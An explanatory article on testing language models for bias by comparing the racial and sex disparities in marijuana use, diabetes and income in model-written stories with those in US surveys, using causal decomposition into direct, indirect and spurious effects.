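# Comparing language models with survey data on health and substance use: when group disparities are amplified, dampened or reversed

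## The question and the background it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can describe invented people of any race, sex or age. Researchers can generate many such descriptions, calculate how often the people in them use drugs or have diabetes or depression, and compare these rates with those in national health surveys. They can then check whether a difference between groups is larger in the descriptions than in the survey, smaller, or reversed.

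A language model can reverse a disparity that appears in survey data. In the US government's 2023 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, Black and Hispanic adults were about 3.8 percentage points less likely to use marijuana monthly than White adults of the same age, sex, education and income. In *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Drago Plečko found that they were about 4.3 points more likely to in stories written by Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that anyone can download.

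### From stories to an implied distribution

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random, with likelier tokens picked more often. The software adds that token to the text, and the process repeats until the story ends. This random selection, called sampling, is why the same prompt produces a different story each time. A setting called temperature can shift the selection towards the likeliest tokens or away from them. Plečko kept it at 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

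One of his example prompts asks for a story about a 24-year-old White woman that mentions her education, her income and whether she smokes marijuana every month. In the reply he prints, Sophia has a degree in environmental science, earns $30,000 to $39,999 a year at an outdoor-gear shop and smokes monthly with friends. These details can't be marked right or wrong because Sophia is invented. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Who Should Be Generated?* that no single invented character can be an error. One can check the model's output only across repeated responses.

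For each survey, Plečko had a language model write 8,192 stories, each from a prompt containing the race, sex and age of a real respondent. A second language model, the annotator, extracted the education, income and marijuana use from each story. The result is a table with one row per person, laid out like the survey data, so the same formulas work on both.

The rates and associations in such a table make up the model's *implied distribution*. In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) treat this distribution as fixed only once the model, the prompt and the sampling settings are fixed. A different prompt may well give a different distribution. The implied distribution describes the model's outputs, and the method does not assume that the model has beliefs, although Plečko sometimes writes of what a model "believes" about minorities.

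Using more stories makes the estimates more precise. With 100 stories, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, which is larger than most of the differences at issue. With 8,192 stories, the margin falls to about one point. Comparisons between groups are less precise, because each group gets only some of the stories and the analyst must also adjust for age, income and the other characteristics. For example, the margin on the 4.3-point figure for Gemma is 2.9 points.

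Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) used a quicker method for short answers in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, the work that led up to the story method. They gave models multiple-choice survey questions and recorded the probability of each answer letter. In their example, the question is whether a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana. If the model gives the letter for "yes" a probability of 0.01 and the letter for "no" 0.03, the implied rate is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03), or 25%. If a company hides those probabilities, the tester can ask the same question many times and count the answers.

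They also asked models to state a percentage, and the two approaches gave different results. The tasks were simple, with one outcome and one background characteristic. On a scale where 0 means no better than spreading the probability evenly over the answers and 100 means indistinguishable from the survey data, the best models averaged 22 with multiple choice and 41 with stated percentages. A claim about the rate a model implies is therefore incomplete without a description of how the tester asked for it.

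### Parity and reality

After obtaining a model's implied distribution, a tester needs a standard to compare it with. One standard is *parity*, which requires the model to treat groups alike, so any difference between them counts against it. The other is *reality*, under which the model's rates should match measured ones and a difference between groups counts against it only where it departs from the data. Suppose a hypothetical survey finds diabetes in 10% of group A and 15% of group B.

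| | Group A | Group B | Parity | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 12% | 12% | pass | fail |
| Model 2 | 10% | 15% | fail | pass |

No model can pass both tests when the groups' measured rates differ. Gemma's marijuana stories failed both, because they differed between the groups, and in the opposite direction to the survey.

Most tests of bias in language models use parity. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a widely used collection of benchmarks, counts a model as free of bias in demographic representation if it mentions different social groups at equal rates. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, give the general form. Take some measured outcome M, such as an error rate, and require that it differ between any two groups G and G′ by no more than a small tolerance:

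$$|M(G) - M(G')| \le \varepsilon$$

Their survey of the field also lists the reality yardstick as "replicated distributions", meaning that a word should be as likely for a group in the model's output as in a reference dataset. They do not rank the two yardsticks, and hold that no specification of fairness is universal.

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models, from a search that ended in July 2024, and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring group differences. One typical benchmark measures whether the chance of a "yes" to a loan or a job changes with the applicant's race, sex or age. Parity is appealing for decisions like that, but it suits questions badly when the correct answer differs between groups. For example, the US military draft applies only to men, so a model that treats the sexes alike on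 that point is wrong. Health risks also differ between groups. Plečko and colleagues give the example of a 45-year-old woman with persistent fatigue who asks a chatbot for her baseline probability of diabetes. An estimate that ignores how diabetes varies across the population is of little use to her.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, put the conflict into a formula. They collected 19 US statistics, diabetes and obesity rates among them, and asked models which group has the highest or lowest value. One score is accuracy. Another is entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its answers over the groups, running from 0 (always the same group) to 1 (perfectly even). If a question offers k groups and the model is right a fraction a of the time, its evenness can be at most

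$$g_k(a) = -\frac{1-a}{\log k}\,\log\frac{1-a}{k-1} \;-\; \frac{a \log a}{\log k}$$

With four racial groups and 70% accuracy, the ceiling is about 0.68, and at full accuracy it is 0. But the ceiling applies to a single set of answers. A model can correctly identify the group in which a disease is more common and still decline to guess, from race alone, which of four people has it. Huang and colleagues test for both, using factual questions about groups and separate scenarios about individuals.

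Comparing a model with reality also requires choosing which real-world figure to use. Zheng and colleagues asked each of six models 30 times to create a chief executive in the United States. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of residents, while equal shares would make the figure 50%. These models exceed all three benchmarks, but a model that produced 50% women would closely match the residents while still overrepresenting women among executives. The choice is easier with health surveys, because a diabetes rate among US adults has a fairly clear real-world counterpart, though the tester must still specify the population and the year.

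Matching reality does not make a model fair. Okanović and colleagues note that a model that generated data exactly as the world does would reproduce existing disparities. A mismatch may only mean that the model lacks the relevant fact, which is why *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) leaves out the fact-based half of Wang and colleagues' benchmark.

### The causal terms

A gap between two rates does not show how it arose. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) illustrates this with admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where men were 14% more likely than women to get in. Applicants chose a department, and that choice may have depended on their gender and in turn affected their chances. It would be discrimination if admissions officers directly favoured men, but many people would judge the gap differently if it came from the choice of department.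 More data on the gap alone would not distinguish between these explanations.

To separate such explanations, the analyst gives each variable a role. The *protected attribute*, written X, is the group characteristic under study. In the marijuana comparison it is race, with White adults as the comparison group (x0) and Black and Hispanic adults, whom Plečko pools, as the protected group (x1). The outcome, Y, is monthly marijuana use. The *disparity* is the plain difference in the outcome's rate between the two groups, before any adjustment:

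$$E[Y \mid X = x_1] - E[Y \mid X = x_0]$$

A *confounder*, Z, is a background variable, such as age, that is associated with group membership and also affects the outcome. The Black and Hispanic adults in the survey are younger on average, and younger adults use more marijuana, so age alone raises these groups' rate of use. A *mediator*, W, is a variable through which group membership is assumed to affect the outcome. The mediators here are education and income, and the mediator in the Berkeley example is department choice.

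A *mechanism* is the rule that produces one variable from its causes, with some room for chance. In the real world, the mechanism for income produces a person's income from their race, age, sex and unmeasured factors. A language model that writes about incomes also has a mechanism for income, in the sense that its stories give certain incomes to some kinds of people more often than to others.

Once these roles are assigned, an analyst can divide a disparity into a direct part, an indirect part that runs through the mediators, and a spurious part that comes from the confounders. The 3.8 and 4.3 points for marijuana are both direct parts. Plečko compares each part in the model with the same part in the survey and labels the result *amplification* if the model's effect has the same sign as the survey's and is larger, *dampening* if it has the same sign and is smaller, and *reversal* if it has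 the opposite sign.

### From predictors to generative models

This way of dividing disparities comes from research on prediction systems, such as software that scores loan applicants or defendants. Plečko and Bareinboim built a general framework for it around the standard fairness model, a diagram with four roles, X, Z, W and Y. They were motivated partly by US discrimination law, under which courts consider whether a practice caused a disparity and employers can defend some practices as necessary to the business. A court therefore needs to know which route produced the disparity. In May 2026 Plečko extended the framework to generative models, which produce text, images or data rather than a single score.

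He starts from a difference between predictors and generative models. A predictor supplies only the outcome. A program that estimates a patient's risk of diabetes takes the patient's real age, race, education and income as given, so the real-world processes that produced those facts carry over unchanged. If the disparity in the program's estimates differs from the real one, the difference can come only from its rule for the outcome. A generative model can supply the other variables too. When asked for a story about an American adult, it may choose the person's race, age, education and income along with the diagnosis, and all of those choices follow the model's mechanisms rather than the world's.

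Okanović and colleagues illustrate the complication with invented job applicants. The user gives a sex and an age, and the model fills in education, employment and salary. The education it generates then influences the salary it generates, so a skewed rule for education affects pay even if the model's rule for pay is accurate. A user can also give the salary and ask for the sex, which no ordinary salary predictor would infer. Plečko leaves this reverse case out of his framework.

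For the forward case, Plečko replaces the world's mechanisms with the model's in stages. At the first stage, the model supplies only the outcome, as a predictor would, and everything else comes from the survey. At the next, it also supplies the mediators, and at the last it generates the whole person, including race and age. The Gemma result comes from the middle stage, where race, sex and age came from the survey and the model generated education, income and marijuana use. The reversal could therefore come from the way Gemma links race to marijuana use, from the education and income it assigns to each group, or from both. He compares the stages to distinguish these explanations.

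## Choosing the survey, the groups and the outcome

Testers label a result amplification, dampening or reversal by comparing the model's figure with the survey's, so choosing a different survey, year or grouping can change the label even when the model's output stays the same. Plečko took data on marijuana use from the 2023 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) and data on diabetes from the 2023 Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS).

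### The surveys

The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), a US government agency, runs NSDUH every year. The survey covers civilians aged 12 or older who live in households or in group settings such as college dormitories, shelters and halfway houses. Respondents report their own drug use, in person or online. The survey excludes residents of jails, nursing homes and mental health institutions, military personnel on active duty, and homeless people outside shelters, according to SAMHSA's *Marijuana Use or Opioid Misuse in the Past Year* (2025). Its measure of marijuana use includes smoking, vaping and other methods. Plečko's short example prompt is narrower because it is about smoking marijuana every month, but the full prompt in his experiments is about marijuana use last month.

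BRFSS is a telephone survey that state health departments conduct with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). CDC defines the survey's population as adults who live outside institutions. Interviewers don't survey people in group homes or military barracks. They call landlines and cell phones, and may try a number up to 15 times. On a landline, they choose one adult in the household at random.

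Many people never answer or refuse. In CDC's *The Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System’s 2024 Summary Data Quality Report* (2025), the median response rate across states and territories is 43.9%, with a range from 30.7% to 64.8%. Because interviewers can't always tell whether an unanswered number belongs to an eligible person, CDC estimates how many do:

$$\text{response rate} = \frac{I}{K + eU}$$

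Here I is the number of interviews, K is the number of phone numbers known to be eligible, U is the number of phone numbers whose status is unknown, and e is the eligible share of those whose status is known.

All states ask the same core questions and can add optional modules, as CDC's *BRFSS 0920-1061 Change Request Template* explains. Data from an optional module therefore cover only the states that chose it. Even data from the core questions can leave out some states. CDC's *BRFSS Weighting and Comparability Technical Documentation* lists only 48 states as taking part in 2023.

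Survey respondents don't mirror the population, so each one has a *weight*, roughly the number of people they represent. Suppose 70 of 100 respondents are women, in a population that is half women, and that 20% of the women and 30% of the men use marijuana. The unweighted rate is 23%. Weighting the responses so that each sex counts for half gives 25%, which is the better estimate for the population. Plečko drew his rows with probability proportional to the weights.

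Weights can correct for a shortage of young men in the sample, but not for a lower willingness to take part among young men who use marijuana. They also can't account for people outside the survey's population. NSDUH excludes people in jail or prison, so it leaves out a larger share of Black adults than of White adults. In BRFSS, a language barrier can prevent an interview, which may exclude more Hispanic adults than White adults. Plečko's prompt specifies adults living in the United States, without these exclusions, so the model's answers and the survey's estimates refer to slightly different populations.

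Two other surveys are useful for comparison. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), also from CDC, combines interviews with physical examinations, and researchers have used it to check models' depression scores. The Census Bureau's American Community Survey (ACS) collects social and economic data every year. Plečko used it for a comparison outside health, on whether employed women are more likely than employed men to earn less than $50,000 a year.

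### Errors that differ by group

NSDUH can count only the drug use that people admit to. If one group conceals more of its use than another, the disparity measured by the survey will be wrong. Researchers can check for this by comparing people's answers with urine or hair tests, but they need a separate accuracy figure for each racial group, because an overall figure doesn't show whether one group conceals more than another.

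A small difference in honesty between the groups couldn't explain the reversal for marijuana. In 2023, according to SAMHSA, 17.1% of White adults reported using marijuana in the past month. Plečko's direct effect of −3.8 points implies a reported rate of about 13.3% for Black and Hispanic adults with the same ages, education and incomes as those White adults. For the true rates to be equal, Black and Hispanic users would have to admit their use only 78% as often as White users (13.3 / 17.1). For the true effect to be as large as Gemma's 4.3 points, they would have to admit it about 62% as often, assuming that all White users answered honestly. The survey estimate has a margin of 1.8 points, however. If the reported effect were really −2.0, the true rates would be equal if Black and Hispanic users admitted their use 88% as often.

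Diabetes raises a different problem. BRFSS records whether a person has received a diagnosis, so it misses people who have diabetes and don't know it. NHANES takes blood samples and can find some of those people. If doctors diagnose a smaller share of cases in one group, perhaps because its members see doctors less often, BRFSS will understate that group's rate by more. Here is a hypothetical example, in which the model's stories match the true rates exactly:

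| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have diabetes | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| Share of cases diagnosed | 80% | 70% | |
| Rate in the survey | 8% | 10.5% | 2.5 points |
| Rate in the model's stories | 10% | 15% | 5 points |

A tester would label this amplification, because the model's difference is twice the survey's. If doctors instead diagnosed 70% of cases in group A and 90% in group B, the survey difference would rise to 6.5 points, and the same stories would count as dampening. Even equal shares cause some error. If doctors diagnosed 80% of cases in both groups, the survey difference would be 4 points rather than 5.

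A tester can avoid part of this problem by asking the model for the same thing that the survey measures. For example, the tester can ask for a story about someone whose doctor has diagnosed diabetes, because a person who "has diabetes" may be undiagnosed. Even then, the survey is a good standard only for diagnoses. A model that reproduced the diagnosis rates above would understate the true difference in disease by half.

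### What pooling Black and Hispanic adults hides

Plečko pools Black and Hispanic adults, but one group uses marijuana at a higher rate than White adults and the other at a lower rate. The table gives SAMHSA's figures for adults who used marijuana in the past month, along with a pooled rate calculated from SAMHSA's counts of users.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| White | 17.1% | 17.8% |
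| Hispanic | 13.3% | 12.4% |
| Black and Hispanic, pooled | 15.9% | 14.7% |

In 2023 the Black rate was 2.5 points above the White rate and the Hispanic rate was 3.8 points below it. Pooling the Black and Hispanic groups gives a single difference of −1.2 points, which describes neither group.

Adjusting for other characteristics doesn't remove the contrast. SAMHSA combined the surveys from 2022 to 2024 and compared past-year marijuana use among adults of similar age, sex, education, poverty level, region and type of county. It reported the results as *odds ratios*, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and a ratio of 1 means that two groups have the same odds. Relative to White adults, the ratio was 0.96 for Black adults, which was not significantly different from 1, and 0.57 for Hispanic adults. If a White adult has a 24.4% chance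 of having used marijuana, the average for White adults, these ratios imply a chance of about 23.7% for a similar Black adult and 15.5% for a similar Hispanic adult.

Plečko's negative direct effect for minorities therefore probably reflects Hispanic adults much more than Black adults, although he used past-month data and adjusted for fewer characteristics. We can't tell from the pooled figure for Gemma whether the model overstated marijuana use for Black characters, Hispanic characters or both. If the survey's direct effect for Black adults is close to zero, a positive effect in stories about Black characters would be an error but might not be a clear reversal.

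The mix of Black and Hispanic adults in the pooled group can also produce an error by itself. Hispanic adults make up about 59% of that group in the 2023 survey, but at Plečko's last stage the model generates people's race too, so it may produce a different mix. Suppose a model gave every group exactly its 2023 rate of marijuana use, but 80% of the minority people it generated were Black. The plain disparity would reverse, because the pooled rate would be 18.3%, which is 1.2 points above the White rate instead of 1.2 points below.

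Researchers usually pool groups because estimates for small groups are noisy. The past-month rate for American Indian and Alaska Native adults fell from 29.8% in 2023 to 21.7% in 2024, but the drop was not statistically significant. Plečko's comparison leaves out this group, along with Asian and multiracial adults. SAMHSA pooled years instead of groups, which gave it about 166,000 adults. Pooling years seems better here, since the Black and Hispanic rates differ more from each other than either does from the White rate in most of the comparisons above. BRFSS is large enough to give separate diabetes estimates for Black and Hispanic adults from a single year.

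### Which outcome counts as worse

Plečko codes each outcome so that 1 is the worse result: using marijuana, having diabetes or earning less than $50,000. A positive effect then means a disadvantage for the protected group, and a negative effect means an advantage. Few people would object to coding diabetes as the worse result, but doing the same for marijuana use is a value judgement. The survey counts an adult who used it once in the past month, legally and without harm, the same as someone who can't stop using it. NSDUH also measures substance use disorders, which would be easier to defend as a bad outcome.

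Recoding the outcome so that not using marijuana counted as 1 would flip the sign of every effect in both the survey and the model. The labels would therefore stay the same, but the description of who is better off would change. Under Plečko's coding, Gemma turned an advantage for Black and Hispanic adults into a disadvantage. Someone who regards marijuana use as neutral can accept that Gemma reversed the survey effect without accepting that description. They may still worry about how others will use the output, for example if an employer holds marijuana use against an applicant.

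### Sample size

Plečko used 8,192 rows from each survey. NSDUH interviews about 55,000 adults a year on average, and BRFSS completes more than 400,000 interviews, according to DataLumos, an archive of government data. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample size. If these were simple random samples, using only 8,192 rows would make the margins about 2.6 times as wide for NSDUH and seven times as wide for BRFSS. The actual increase is smaller, because unequal weights make the full surveys less precise than simple random samples of the same size.

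The limit of 8,192 rows per survey makes sense for the models, because ten models, three surveys and three stages already require about 740,000 stories. But the survey's own effects require no stories, so an analyst could estimate them from the full data. At best, this would reduce the margin of error on the −3.8 points for marijuana from 1.8 points to about 0.7. It would help most where the model's effect and the survey's are close in size, since a small error could then change the label.

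Using the same rows for both helps protect the comparison from an unrepresentative sample at the first two stages, where the prompts describe the sampled respondents. If the sample happens to contain too many young Hispanic men, both sides of the comparison will contain too many. An analyst who used the full survey would lose some of this protection.

### The survey year and the latest releases

Plečko's prompts tell the model that the year is 2023, but a model learns from text written over many years. Its stories may reflect older rates of marijuana use, from when fewer states allowed it, so an apparent bias could be outdated information.

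The choice of year can change the label, even between consecutive surveys. The pooled rates above give a difference from White adults of −1.2 points in 2023 and −3.1 in 2024. A model with a difference of −2 points would amplify the 2023 disparity and dampen the 2024 one. None of the three groups' rates changed by a statistically significant amount between those years, so much of the shift may be due to chance. A label is more convincing if it holds for several years of data.

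In its *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases*, SAMHSA permits combining data from 2021 to 2025 for most outcomes but advises against adding data from 2020 or earlier, because the survey's methods changed. CDC likewise warns against directly comparing current BRFSS data with data from before 2011, the year it added cell phones and new weights. Neither survey therefore has a consistent series covering all the years a model's training text might describe.

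Agencies also revise figures they have published. SAMHSA estimates how many adults have a mental illness by using a statistical model fitted to clinical interviews with some NSDUH respondents. For the 2025 release, it rebuilt the model to use newer diagnostic criteria and applied it to every year since 2021. A language model may therefore match the old figures but not the revised ones.

SAMHSA (2026) published the 2025 NSDUH results on July 27, 2026. SAMHSA's *2025 NSDUH Detailed Tables* (2026) include demographic breakdowns, so testers can compare models with data from a more recent year than 2023. Filter's *SAMHSA Reframes National Drug Use Survey, Leaves Fentanyl Problem Intact* reports a sample of 60,447 interviews, down from around 70,000 in recent years, which makes estimates for small groups less precise.

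CDC has released BRFSS data for 2024, including the city and county files in *2024 SMART* (2025), which came out in December 2025. Access to older material has been less certain. Archivists at DataLumos saved BRFSS questionnaires from web snapshots dated January 7, 2025, and stated that the Trump administration had censored the survey's data. Testers who want others to be able to repeat their comparison should keep copies of the questionnaire and data file they used.

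## Splitting a disparity into direct, indirect and spurious parts

In the full 2023 survey, Black and Hispanic adults together used marijuana at a rate 1.2 points below that of White adults, while Plečko's direct effect is −3.8 points. Both figures can be right because the groups also differ in age, education and income, and those differences can offset part of the direct effect. To work out how much each difference contributes, an analyst first has to state which variables affect which.

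### The causal diagrams

A causal diagram records those assumptions as arrows between variables. Plečko uses the same layout for both health surveys and changes only the mediators and the outcome.

| Role | Marijuana (NSDUH) | Diabetes (BRFSS) |
|---|---|---|
| Protected attribute, X | race | race |
| Confounders, Z | age, sex | age, sex |
| Mediators, W | education, income | education, income, body mass index, exercise |
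| Outcome, Y | use in the past month | diagnosis |

Arrows run from race, age and sex to the mediators and the outcome, and from the mediators to the outcome. A two-headed arrow joins race with age and sex to show that race is associated with them for reasons outside the diagram. For example, the Hispanic population is younger on average because of migration and birth rates, not because being Hispanic makes anyone younger.

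An arrow in a causal diagram means that one variable may affect another, but the effect can be zero. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with a simplified model of the Berkeley admissions. Being male raises the probability of admission by α, applying to a science department raises it by β, and the probability of applying to one is λ higher for men than for women. The gap in admission rates between men and women is then α + λβ. The observed gap of 14 percentage points fits α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7, which would mean that gender had no direct effect, although the diagram has an arrow for one. It also fits α = 0.14 and λ = 0, which would mean that the whole gap was a direct effect.

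An analyst makes the main assumptions in a causal diagram by leaving out arrows. Plečko's diagrams assume, possibly wrongly in each case, that race does not directly affect age, that marijuana use does not directly affect income, and that income and marijuana use have no hidden common cause.

### Defining the three effects

The definitions rely on *potential outcomes*, which are the results a person would have under stated conditions. $Y_{x_0}$ is a person's outcome if their race were $x_0$, and $Y_{x_1}$ is their outcome if it were $x_1$, with education and income changing accordingly. $Y_{x_1, W_{x_0}}$ is their outcome if their race were $x_1$ but their education and income were what they would be under $x_0$. For a White respondent, the survey records only $Y_{x_0}$, so the analyst has to estimate the other two.

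For members of the comparison group, the three effects are:

$$\text{DE} = E[Y_{x_1, W_{x_0}} \mid x_0] - E[Y_{x_0} \mid x_0]$$

$$\text{IE} = E[Y_{x_1} \mid x_0] - E[Y_{x_1, W_{x_0}} \mid x_0]$$

$$\text{SE} = E[Y_{x_1} \mid x_1] - E[Y_{x_1} \mid x_0]$$

The direct effect (DE) measures how the outcome changes when race changes and the mediators stay fixed. The indirect effect (IE) measures the effect of then letting the mediators change too. The spurious effect (SE) compares the two actual groups with race set to x1 for both, so the only remaining differences are in the people themselves, such as their age.

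Adding the three lines cancels the middle terms and leaves the plain disparity:

$$\text{DE} + \text{IE} + \text{SE} = E[Y \mid x_1] - E[Y \mid x_0]$$

Plečko's original definitions of the indirect and spurious effects run in the opposite direction, from x1 to x0, and he reverses their signs when he reports results. The formulas above include this reversal, so a positive number always means that a pathway raises the protected group's rate relative to the comparison group's.

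### A worked example

Suppose that a person's chance of using marijuana follows this invented rule, where each bracket is 1 if the description fits and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{rate} = 10\% + 10\,[\text{young}] + 4\,[\text{low income}] - 3\,[\text{minority}]$$

In the majority, 40% of people are young and 30% have low incomes. In the minority, the shares are 60% and 50%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that income doesn't depend on age within either group. The analyst starts with the majority and changes one thing at a time.

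| Step | Calculation | Rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority as they are | 10 + 10 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.3 | 15.2% | |
| Change race, keep incomes | 15.2 − 3 | 12.2% | −3.0 (direct) |
| Let incomes change too | 12.2 + 4 × (0.5 − 0.3) | 13.0% | +0.8 (indirect) |
| Switch to the minority's ages | 13.0 + 10 × (0.6 − 0.4) | 15.0% | +2.0 (spurious) |

The gap is −0.2 points, so a raw comparison would show almost no disparity. A language model that gave both groups a rate of 15% would look accurate even if it had missed the direct, indirect and spurious effects.

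The order of the steps doesn't matter here, because low income adds 4 points in both groups. Suppose instead that it adds 8 points for the minority and still 4 for the majority. Changing race first, with the majority's incomes, shifts the rate by −3 + 4 × 0.3, or −1.8 points, and then changing incomes adds 8 × 0.2, or 1.6. If the analyst changed incomes first, the indirect effect would be 0.8 and the direct effect −1.0. Both orders total −0.2 but divide it differently. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) gives the general rule that the total causal effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect measured in reverse. An analyst who instead added the −1.8 to the 0.8 would get the wrong total, −1.0. Plečko's sign convention avoids this mistake, but his direct effect still depends on the incomes used to measure it, which are the comparison group's.

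### The survey results

The table below shows Plečko's estimates for the three surveys, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. The last column is the sum of the three parts. The last row compares employed women with employed men.

| Outcome | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana use | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 0.2 ± 0.7 | 1.8 ± 1.0 | −1.8 |
| Diabetes | 5.7 ± 2.0 | 2.7 ± 1.3 | −5.2 ± 1.3 | 3.2 |
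| Low income, by sex | 10.4 ± 1.9 | 0.3 ± 1.3 | 0.5 ± 2.7 | 11.2 |

For marijuana, the sum is close to the −1.2 points in the full survey, and sampling error in a sample of 8,192 could easily explain the difference. The younger ages of Black and Hispanic adults raised their rate by 1.8 points, which offset about half of the direct effect.

The indirect effect for marijuana is indistinguishable from zero. Education and income may have little influence on marijuana use, or their effects may cancel out. For example, if less education raised use and lower income reduced it, a group with less of both could show no net effect.

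The raw gap in diabetes is about 3 points, but the direct and indirect effects add up to 8.4, the gap one would expect if the groups had the same mix of ages and sexes. The minority group is younger, which raises its marijuana use but narrows the raw diabetes gap, since diabetes becomes more common with age. About a third of the 8.4 points is indirect, operating through education, income, body mass index (weight relative to height) and exercise. The remaining 5.7 points are direct, which means only that these four mediators don't account for them. Diet, family history, medical care, stress and differences in how often doctors diagnose the disease could all contribute.

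For income, Plečko's estimate of a small indirect effect shows only that the mediators (education, hours worked and type of employer) make a small net contribution to the disparity. He concludes that the disparity doesn't flow through them, but their separate effects could offset each other. Employed women in the United States tend to have more education than employed men, which would lower their risk of low pay, but they also tend to work fewer hours, which would raise it.

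### Calculating the effects from survey data

No survey records what a White respondent would do if they were Black, so the analyst needs a formula that replaces potential outcomes with observed rates. If the diagram is correct, this one works:

$$E[Y_{x_y, W_{x_w}} \mid X = x_z] = \sum_{z,w} E[Y \mid x_y, z, w]\; P(w \mid x_w, z)\; P(z \mid x_z)$$

Read from right to left, the expression takes the ages and sexes of one group, assigns the mediators that a second group has at those ages, and applies the outcome rates that a third group has at those ages and mediator values. The three groups can be the same or different. For the 12.2% in the worked example, the ages and incomes come from the majority and the rates of marijuana use come from the minority.

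Subtracting two such averages gives the direct effect:

$$\text{DE} = \sum_{z,w} \big(E[Y \mid x_1, z, w] - E[Y \mid x_0, z, w]\big)\, P(z, w \mid x_0)$$

The analyst compares the two groups' rates among people with the same characteristics, then averages the differences, giving most weight to the characteristics most common in the comparison group.

The formula gives the causal effects only under strong assumptions. *Associations of COVID-19 Hospitalizations, ICU Admissions, and Mortality*, a study of Black and White residents of Louisiana, lists four that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele set out. The analyst must account for every common cause of

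1. the exposure (here, race) and the outcome;
2. the mediator and the outcome;
3. the exposure and the mediator.

The fourth assumption is that the exposure doesn't affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome. The Louisiana researchers found this hard to defend, because a long history of racial inequality may have shaped many things they couldn't measure.

Childhood neighborhood is a plausible example for marijuana. Race affects where families live, and the neighborhood could affect both a child's later income and their later drug use. Treating neighborhood as a confounder would be wrong, because race influences it. If the survey asked about it, the analyst could include it among the mediators, since Plečko's method handles them together.

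The direction of the arrows can also be wrong. BRFSS records current weight and exercise, while a diagnosis may be years old. People who start exercising because they were diagnosed with diabetes would make exercise look less protective than it is, which would distort both the indirect and direct effects.

Finally, the groups must overlap. If a combination of age, education and income occurred among White respondents but not among Black or Hispanic respondents, the data would contain no rate to put into the formula for that combination.

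### What "direct" means when the variables change

Moving a variable between Z and W doesn't change the direct effect, because the last formula uses only their joint distribution in the comparison group. If income were a confounder in the worked example, the direct effect would still be −3.0, but the indirect effect would fall from 0.8 to zero and the spurious effect would rise from 2.0 to 2.8.

According to *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities*, the remaining difference represents the whole effect of race if socioeconomic position is a confounder, but only the part that bypasses socioeconomic position if it is a mediator. In the second case, mistaking that part for the whole effect would leave out 2.7 of the 8.4 points for diabetes.

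Whether to treat a variable as a confounder or a mediator may depend on when the survey measured it. The review suggests that socioeconomic position at birth can act as a confounder, because earlier social and historical processes shaped it, while adult position is more plausibly a mediator. Plečko's surveys measure adult income and education, so his choice to treat them as mediators is reasonable. Other variables, such as zip code, are harder to place. Plečko and Bareinboim list zip code as an example of a confounder, which by their definition race doesn't influence. It is hard to accept that race doesn't influence where people live in a country where landlords and lenders have discriminated by race.

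Expert knowledge narrows the choice of diagram but may not settle it. Okanović and colleagues tested whether language models could propose suitable diagrams from variable names. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, matched the reference diagram in 51 of 60 attempts. In some of the other nine, it differed from the reference on whether the content of an online post was a mediator between the author's language and the post's removal, or a background variable. The researchers considered both answers defensible, since "content" could mean the text as written or the idea behind it.

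Leaving a variable out altogether is more serious because it changes the estimate of the direct effect. Without age, the estimate in the worked example would be −1.0 instead of −3.0, because it would include the 2.0 points due to age.

Plečko's diagram for income includes region as a confounder, but neither of his health diagrams does. This matters for marijuana because state laws differ. Suppose that legalization raises use by 5 points, and that 60% of White adults but only 40% of minority adults live in states that have legalized it. The law would then contribute 5 × (0.4 − 0.6), or −1.0 point, to the disparity. With no variable for state or region, that point would count as part of the direct effect of race. The real shares may be different, and they probably differ between Black and Hispanic adults, so the correction could go either way. Part of the −3.8 may reflect where people live,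 so it would be a mistake to read it as a difference in attitudes to marijuana.

### Estimating the effects

The formula requires a rate for every combination of characteristics, and many combinations have few respondents. Plečko therefore fits two kinds of statistical model and combines their predictions. One kind predicts the outcome from race, age, sex and the mediators. The other predicts the probability that a person belongs to each racial group, given their other characteristics.

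To estimate how often White adults would use marijuana under the minority group's rates, the method first applies the outcome model to the White adults' characteristics. It then checks the model against the minority respondents, giving more weight to those who resemble White adults. If the model predicts a rate of 12% for these respondents but their weighted rate is 13%, the method adds one percentage point to its estimate.

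This estimator is *doubly robust*, meaning that with enough data it converges on the correct value if either the outcome model or the group model is right. Plečko fits both models with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. To prevent the models from reproducing answers they were trained on, he also uses *cross-fitting*, in which the models that make predictions for one part of the data are trained only on the other parts.

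Double robustness doesn't protect against a wrong diagram. Even if both models were perfect, the direct effect would still include the influence of any omitted variable. The confidence intervals don't account for a wrong diagram either, because they measure only the uncertainty from having a finite sample.

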